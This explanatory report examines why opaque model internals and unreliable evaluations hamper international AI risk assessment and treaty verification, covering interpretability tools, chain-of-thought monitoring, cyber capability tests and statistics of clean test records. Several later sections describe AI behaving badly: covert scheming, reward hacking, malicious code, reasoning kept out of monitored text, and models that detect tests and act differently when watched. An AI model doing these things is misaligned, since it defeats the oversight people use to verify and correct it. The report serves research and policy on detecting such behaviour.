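# Why Limited Knowledge of How AI Systems Work Hinders International Risk Assessment and Verification

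## What governments need to know about advanced AI, and what they lack

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A single model can write software, answer questions in virology and hold a conversation in many languages. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and most of those companies are in the United States and China. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts. Most governments therefore have to judge a technology that others made. They want to know how dangerous a given model is, and whether what other governments and companies promise about their models is true. Both are hard to find out, largely because of how developers make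 models.

### How a model is made

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Layers of small calculating units pass values to one another, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The model takes in text as numbers and predicts the next word or piece of a word.

Training sets the model's weights, which start out arbitrary and produce worthless predictions. A training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars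 to develop from scratch. In a second stage, post-training, people or automatic checkers score the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company then adds tools, content filters and an interface to make a product such as ChatGPT.

No one writes out line by line what a model will do. An auditor who wants to know when a bank's software refuses a withdrawal can look for the line of code that contains the rule, but no line of code contains a model's knowledge of viruses. If the model can explain how to grow a virus, that is because the relevant patterns improved its predictions or earned high scores later in training. Developers choose the data, can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, and decide which answers score well, but they still have to examine the finished model to find out what it can do. New abilities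 sometimes appear unpredictably, and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

### Assessing a risk and verifying a claim

Risk assessment means judging how likely and how severe the harms from a system are. Verification means one party checking whether another has told the truth or kept a promise. (Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for checking that a system works as intended.) *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. "Greater confidence" is a modest but realistic standard, because no inspection regime offers certainty.

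Both assessment and verification involve asking a question, gathering evidence, and inferring an answer from it. For example, the Cold War-era Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, and the two looked alike from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how inspectors measured the neutrons coming from a missile to determine which type it was. The two types carried different arrangements of warheads, which gave off different neutron patterns, so inspectors could identify the missile using physics that both sides accepted.

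A model's ability to answer most questions on a virology exam correctly is also evidence. But governments need to know whether the model would help a real person make a pathogen, and there is no agreed method for inferring that from an exam score.

Risk assessment and verification also depend on each other, more for some promises than for others. A state could verify the claim "we ran these tests and the model failed them" without learning whether the model is dangerous. But checking the promise "we will not release a model that could help make a biological weapon" requires carrying out the risk assessment. Negotiators who want a checkable promise may therefore have to accept one that is only loosely related to the danger.

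Rival powers may share an interest in preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but a state that limits its own AI while others don't puts itself at a disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verification could therefore be crucial to any agreement, because without it states may refuse to accept any limits.

### Three gaps in one question

Suppose officials in State A learn that a company in State B has finished a new AI model, and they ask whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

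Some of what governments need to know about an advanced AI model is unknown even to its developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that these models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers had not shown that the models could give such help, but they could not exclude it even though they had the weights and could run any tests they liked. Part of the uncertainty is about factors other than the model, since an attacker also needs materials and equipment, and it is difficult to assess how much of a barrier these still are. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists malicious use of biology by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It notes that studies show AI lowering the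 expertise an attacker needs, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The Panel's mandate covers only non-military matters, so it does not extend to states' own weapons programmes.

The company knows a second part of the answer, which its government may not. Its staff know what data went into training, how the model performed in tests, and how it behaves with the safeguards switched off. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished the technical problem that models are hard to interpret, even for their developers, from the institutional problem that companies treat their data, methods and procedures as commercially sensitive. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it means government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, from tests that the developers largely designed. The company may also be using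 a model internally that nobody outside has seen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls for developers to report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of such models. Without these reports, the government of State B may know little more about the model than State A does.

State A must either trust what State B's government says it knows or find out for itself. State B has reasons to withhold information. Detailed results would show how advanced its industry is, and a precise account of what the model can do with pathogens would help anyone planning to misuse it. A plain denial is weak evidence, because State B would issue one whether or not it was true.

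Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in even a sincere safety pledge without external verification. Dong is not a neutral observer, and much of the article accuses Washington of using safety language to protect its own firms, but the account of mutual distrust holds up without that accusation. Most other states face the problem with both American and Chinese systems, because they lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, as do many advanced economies.

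Closing one of these gaps can leave the others unchanged. If the company told its government everything, and that government passed it all to State A, State A would still share the company's uncertainty. Scientific ignorance limits what anyone can infer from the evidence, even when none of it is secret. Likewise, a breakthrough in understanding models would do little for State A if its experts had no access to this one.

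If the company publishes the model's weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has done with several of its models, State A's experts can download the model and test it without anyone's permission. This closes much of the gap between the two states for that model, although the training data and any unreleased successor stay hidden. Publishing the weights may also increase the danger, because nobody can recall a published model, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see who is running it or intervene. Any risks that testing reveals are therefore harder to address.

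### A missile and a model

People who think about AI treaties often begin with nuclear arms control, because rival superpowers made it work while expecting each other to cheat. Its methods relied on missiles being large objects in particular places, which satellites could photograph and inspectors could count, and each additional missile needed its own engine. A model's weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original, so an inspector who watches a state delete a model cannot tell how many copies remain elsewhere. Developers can also transfer abilities without the file by training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

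Governments also need to know what a model can do. Engineers design a missile for a certain range and payload, and both sides understand what happens when it lands, but developers find out what a model can do by testing it after they have built it. Its abilities can also change. Further training, better tools or more computing time for each question can all raise a model's performance, whereas a missile in its silo has the same range next year as it has today. Good and bad uses are also harder to separate. A state can give up a class of missiles without affecting its hospitals or software firms, but the ability that lets a model write useful code also lets it help write malware.

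Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, write that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently against objective standards. No comparable method exists for detecting in advance that an AI system will cause harm. They also discuss three contrasts that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies drive AI. Nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may be different by the time slow negotiations end.

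The contrast over infrastructure holds for copying a model, which needs no factory, but not for training one. Training a frontier model takes an industrial quantity of chips and weeks of work, as the figures above show. Inspectors would therefore still have something physical to look at, though it would be the training facility rather than the model itself.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that no historical analogy captures AI fully, and they leave out chemical weapons treaties to keep their argument cohesive, although those treaties also had to deal with materials that have peaceful uses. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds plausible similarities between nuclear and AI verification. In both fields, verifiers must cover companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, cope with well-resourced adversaries, and account for dual-use items across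 a whole country. The main difference it identifies is that AI security was a fairly low priority for states in 2023, so they were probably less willing to accept costly inspections, though that could change as the risks became more pressing.

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

By 2026 the risks were pressing enough that heads of government were discussing them. In April the American company Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos and at first gave access only to selected institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that within a few weeks of testing, advanced models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Such software runs in every country, yet most governments had no means of examining the models that could break it. On 4 August the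 UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and, as Dong noted, caused no known harm. Governments had to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it might be too late. They also had fewer verified arms limits to build on, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, had expired in February. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a new dialogue between the two countries was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

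## Why developers cannot read a model's behaviour from its inner workings

A company that holds a model's weights can record every multiplication and addition the model performs on an input. Nobody yet knows how to turn that record into a statement like "this model will explain how to grow a virus if the user claims to be developing a vaccine". The Standard's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes an input.

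### What happens in one layer

A layer receives a list of activations, or vector, from the layer before it. Each unit multiplies each number in the list by a corresponding weight and adds the results. If the incoming vector is (2, 1) and the unit's weights are 3 and −4, the sum is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2. Many networks then replace any negative sum with zero. The results from all the units form the vector that goes to the next layer, which repeats the process.

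A unit rarely stands for just one concept, because a model deals with far more concepts than it has units. An inspector therefore usually can't find a single unit for viruses and watch when it switches on. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many units, and these directions overlap.

Two activations can represent three concepts this way. For example, "virus" could be the direction (1, 0), "Spanish" (−0.5, 0.87) and "computer code" (−0.5, −0.87). These point as far apart as three arrows on a page can. When a text involves several concepts, the activations are the sum of their directions. A developer can test for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. A total above zero counts as a detection.

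| Concepts in the text | Activations | Virus | Spanish | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spanish | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Virus and Spanish | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second activation is positive for Spanish, negative for code and zero for viruses, so anyone who studied it alone would struggle to interpret it. The test still finds the right concepts when a text involves one or two of them. When a text involves all three, the arrows cancel and the test detects nothing, so the scheme works only if most concepts are absent from most texts. A real model has thousands of activations at each point in the text, which leaves room for a vast number of directions that hardly interfere with one another. But the file of weights doesn't list these directions, so researchers have to find them.

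### Probes

The simplest way to find a direction is to choose a concept in advance. A researcher might collect a thousand passages about viruses and a thousand about other subjects, run the model on all of them, and save the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation vector h and computes p = σ(w·h + b), the estimated probability that the passage concerns viruses. Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the example above, w = (1, 0) would work. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described probes of this kind in a 2016 paper.

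Researchers usually test the probe on passages that were not used to train it. If it still sorts them correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. But the probe may be detecting only technical vocabulary or sentence length, if the virus passages happen to differ from the others in those ways.

A probe can also recover information that the model encodes but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic. They add that each probe measures only the concept its designer specified. A probe for viruses, for example, will not detect a danger that nobody thought to look for.

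### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the whole list of directions without anyone naming the concepts first. Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The autoencoder is trained on a large collection of activation vectors recorded while the model processes ordinary text.

The autoencoder is itself a small network. For each activation vector x it computes a longer list of numbers f, one for each candidate feature and none below zero. It then builds a copy of the original vector, x̂, by adding up the features' directions in the proportions given by f. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

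L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each vector with only a few features. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the penalty.

If the autoencoder has already found the three correct directions, it can copy the vector (0.5, 0.87) from the Spanish text about a virus perfectly by setting virus and Spanish to 1 and code to 0. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Setting virus and Spanish to 0.9 instead gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19, so training favours an answer that understates both concepts. With λ = 2, the lowest loss comes from setting everything to zero, which removes both concepts from the description. The researcher therefore has to compromise between accuracy and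 simplicity when choosing λ.

The features are numbered but have no names. A person or another model looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description. Gurnee and colleagues note that this step adds to the considerable cost of training the dictionary, which is the researchers' term for the full set of features.

An autoencoder's features may describe a model's activations accurately without explaining its behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a dictionary of features can be sparse and look meaningful without playing any part in producing a behaviour. For instance, a feature might respond to every passage about viruses, yet switching it off might leave the model's answers about viruses unchanged. Researchers therefore have to change features and observe the effect on the output, as well as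 measure how accurately the autoencoder reproduces activations.

The features also depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary may split a single virus feature into separate features for influenza, plant viruses and malicious software. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If there is no single correct list of features, two competent inspectors could examine the same weights and produce different lists.

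### Tracing circuits

Knowing which concepts are active does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. The Standard reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic has described generative AI as scaffolding on which circuits grow. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map one of those circuits.

The researcher starts with a single prompt and the dictionary features active on it at each layer, then estimates how much each feature contributed to each feature in later layers. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer, with the estimated contribution marked on each connection.

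These estimates usually come from gradients, which measure how much one value would change if another changed very slightly. Gradients are quick to compute, whereas switching off thousands of features one at a time would take thousands of runs. But estimates from gradients can be wrong for large changes. Suppose a unit subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. If the input is 3, the output is 2, and setting the input to zero lowers the output by 2. The gradient is 1, so the estimated drop is 3, the gradient multiplied by the change in input.

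Removing part of a model and observing how it responds may be a poor guide to how the model normally works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of intervening on the model, and if those interventions produce states that the model's training covered. Gradient methods fail the first condition, and removal methods fail the second because taking out part of a model puts it in a state that its training did not cover.

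The completeness test in *From Approximation to Emergence* checks whether a circuit, a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour, leaves anything out. It replaces all the internal values outside the circuit with values drawn from a baseline. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it. The model may still produce the same behaviour in another way on other prompts, so the paper recommends further tests for alternative mechanisms. For example, an inspector might trace in full how a model refuses a question about pathogens in English and still learn little about whether it would refuse the same question in Portuguese.

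### Reading words that the model does not write

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, a method that avoids some of these difficulties. It converts an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers measured how a small change in that layer's activations would alter the model's final activations, at the same position and at every later one. They averaged these effects over many positions in a thousand prompts, which removes what is specific to any one prompt and leaves a general link between directions and words. The formula is lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h)), where h is the layer's activations, J is the matrix of averaged effects, and W is the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for each word. Norm rescales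 the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This change is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the model was using the hidden concept. Across 50 questions with a known intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

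A broader test was less successful. The researchers swapped one country, animal, month or number for another and checked whether the model applied the new item correctly in different questions. When they replaced France with China, for example, the model should have named China's capital and main language. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The researchers do not know whether the model calculates with small numbers in some other way or whether the lens has the wrong directions for them.

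The researchers also used the lens to examine ordinary probes. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the hidden intermediate concept and split its direction into the part the lens could express in words and the remainder. The wordlike part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the wordlike part fixed. Most of the information the probe captured was therefore real information about the concept that had little effect on the model's answer.

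The researchers call the whole wordlike part of the activations the J-space. It typically involves about 25 words at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. That percentage doesn't measure its effect on behaviour, which varies by task. When the researchers suppressed the J-space heavily, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify text and answer many factual multiple-choice questions.

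But much of a model's behaviour does not pass through the J-space. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the count directly. An inspector watching the lens while the model broke lines would have seen no sign that it was counting.

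For safety, the most encouraging results came from two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". The other had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The researchers already knew what was wrong with each model, so these words were easier to recognise as signs of the problem than they would be in an unfamiliar model.

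Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The basic lens finds only concepts with a one-word name (strictly, a single entry in the model's vocabulary), and it does not show how those concepts relate to one another. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and some readings from later layers make no sense. The researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model, because a harmful habit that training reinforced often enough might operate outside it, as the line-breaking does.

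These findings come from a company studying its own models. Anthropic invited independent comment, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commentators included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. Their comments do not replicate the findings, but outsiders can examine lens readings for some open models on a public website.

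### The reasoning a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People can read it without special tools, and the structure of a standard language model gives them a reason to take it seriously. The model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next stage. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they suppressed the J-space during school mathematics problems. Performance held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

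In December 2025, OpenAI tested how useful a model's written reasoning is for oversight. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, the study used 13 evaluations of how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour from that reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning generally helped.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. It can be useful to a monitor without being faithful, and some of the process can leave no trace in the text. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", while the output contained only the sentence. The calculation was very simple, and copying a sentence is different from reasoning through a problem. Still, the model kept the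 two tasks separate when instructed, and larger models tended to be better at representing a concept internally while writing about something else.

According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, and called for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

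Astra's design raised a separate worry. In a looped transformer, activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes its next word, so more of the work can happen without text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra's own use of looping than about the possibility that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. Without such a standard, governments that rely on reading chains of thought could lose that ability whenever a company changes the design of its next model.

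### Hope and scepticism about interpretability

Some reasons for optimism are practical. A lens reading needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a company could run it on large numbers of conversations and send the suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The method may also help to change behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give an honest, principled answer whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and the model had to summarise the work. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the words related to ethics and reflection that training had added to the J-space, the score rose to 0.22. In this case they changed a behaviour and identified most of the internal change responsible. On a second test,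 of role-played deception, removing such words undid only part of the improvement.

Another option is to build models that are easier to explain from the start, rather than try to decipher finished ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes this approach and treats faithfulness as a possible training objective. The approach would not help with existing models, which an agreement between states would also have to cover.

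Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, argued in an earlier comment on AI in science that the wish to explain AI in human terms reflects an anthropocentric bias and will become increasingly hard to satisfy. He was writing about predictions that scientists can test against nature. If a model repeatedly predicts experimental results correctly, researchers may be able to manage without an explanation. But an inspector cannot run an experiment to find out how a model will behave in a crisis that has not happened yet.

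In a 2026 *Science* editorial, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West argued that the window for keeping AI intelligible to people is narrowing. Without sustained effort, they warned, people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). They also foresaw AI systems becoming better at modelling people's motives while people find the systems harder to understand.

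The warning that developers may lose the ability to read a model's reasoning is a plausible forecast. Whether it comes true depends on how fast interpretability tools improve and how fast model designs change, and the evidence here measures neither very well. The lens is a real advance on what researchers could do a few years ago, but its results come from models that think mostly in one pass and whose hidden steps correspond to concepts with names. Looped designs could make the chain of thought less informative and the tools built for earlier architectures less effective.

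How much the limits matter also depends on who is using the tools. A company looking for faults benefits from each one it finds, even if it misses others, but a state relying on a rival's promise may care most about the fault that everyone missed. Pettersen suggests a standard short of complete transparency, under which a system is intelligible if people can investigate and challenge it at the level that matters for its use. That is a reasonable aim for a hospital or a court, but it leaves open how much investigation would be enough for weapons risks.

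### What an inspector with the weights could establish

Suppose State B let an inspector from State A study the complete weights of its new model, with enough computers to run it. The inspector could confirm the model's size and design, ask it any question, and record every activation as it answered. If State B had claimed that its developers removed all knowledge of virology from the model, a few detailed, correct answers on the subject would disprove the claim. Probes could show that the activations distinguish dangerous pathogens from harmless ones, and swaps could show that a particular concept affected a particular answer. If the word "secretly" kept appearing in the lens while the model wrote software, the inspector would have good reason to examine the code closely.

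The inspector could not show that a dangerous ability or tendency was absent. A failed probe might mean that the information is missing, or that the researcher looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong pattern. A lens reading that shows nothing dangerous does not rule out behaviour that never passes through the J-space, and an attribution graph covers only one of a practically unlimited number of prompts. The developers face the same limits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that in some cases they already do not.

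A clean result would be even weaker evidence if a developer were deliberately hiding something. The honesty experiment showed that a developer can use training to change which words appear in the lens. The model's behaviour improved along with the words, but the experiment's designers wanted a more honest model. If a state had something to hide and knew which tools to expect, an inspector could not assume that the words and the behaviour would change together.

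## Why test results do not settle what a model can or will do

An inspector who cannot read a model's abilities from its weights can still give it tasks and watch what it does. These tests are called evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone directs it to try. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when nobody has asked for misbehaviour, such as whether it ignores a warning to finish a job. In both cases, the tester sees how the model behaves under particular conditions and has to infer how it would behave under others.

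### From the task to the conclusion

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could carry out a cyberattack without human help. It used a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that this range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

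The testers then had to decide how to run the model. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. AISI gave the model access to the network, explicitly told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of ten attempts.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. A harder network, a smaller token budget or a hint about the first step could each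 have changed the score.

### Why a low score may only reflect the test

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, that may mean it lacks the ability, or that the prompt was unclear, the scaffold was poor, or the run ended too soon. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, since better prompting or tools might raise it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could complete the test called The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions.

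In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model solved 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens and each doubling added 5 points, it would solve 35% with 8 million tokens and 50% with 64 million. Each gain takes twice as many tokens as the last, so testers may run out of money while the score is still rising. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found no budget at which performance levelled off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that even an apparent plateau can mislead, because it may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of turns.

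A cap on tokens first affects a model's results on the hardest tasks, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a fixed cap understates their abilities most.

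Extra computing does not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. It may therefore help less with questions about growing a virus, since a model cannot test its answer without a laboratory.

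AISI knowingly accepts that some of its tests understate what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests so that it can compare models over time. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but a government that wants to know the worst a model could do needs a test with the best tools and the largest budget it can afford. Even then, the score is a lower bound on performance in the test, not on harm outside it, because real networks may have defenders who would stop an attack that succeeds in a simulation.

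### What a clean record proves

In many propensity evaluations, testers hope to see no misbehavior. Suppose a model completes 300 independent runs without misbehaving. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing the same. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they cannot say that it is zero.

As a rule of thumb, a model that passes every test run could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 divided by the number of runs. A popular model might handle a million requests a day, so even a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

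| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But the calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the 300 runs provide only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the limit is about 10%.

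Test runs must also resemble the uses that matter. Most people who talk to a model are not trying to make it fail, but an attacker may try thousands of wordings and needs only one to work. The seriousness of a failure matters too. A company can tolerate 10,000 clumsy summaries a day, but a single usable set of instructions for making a pathogen could be a disaster. For such dangers, no practical number of ordinary test runs would be enough.

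### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that a model fails as often in tests as it does in ordinary use. That assumption may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, three million clean runs would give a very precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, which would be lower than its failure rate in ordinary use.

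OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, ran into this problem in their September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. To reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But both models also mentioned more often in their chains of thought that they might be in a test, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini.

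The researchers tested whether this affected behaviour by editing the models' reasoning. Adding or removing remarks like "This might be an alignment test" changed how often the models acted covertly, so part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising the tests. Awareness rose more, from 2% to 20.6%, during an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety or anti-scheming training. Evaluation awareness can therefore increase without training against scheming.

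Counting such remarks misses any model that recognises a test without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 12 models by asking them up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, such as whether the exchange served a real need. Of these transcripts, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

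These scores do not show that the models would think about testing unprompted, or act differently if they did. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself, and that bound holds only if the models answered honestly. The ability to recognise tests is not confined to American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an organisation called Neo Research found it in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

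Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison of six OpenAI models that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They measured how often each model followed warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models followed warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and only 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

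The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they then had a reason to distrust the warning. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models are a small sample. But if awareness of being tested can push results in either direction, a tester cannot correct for it by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real use.

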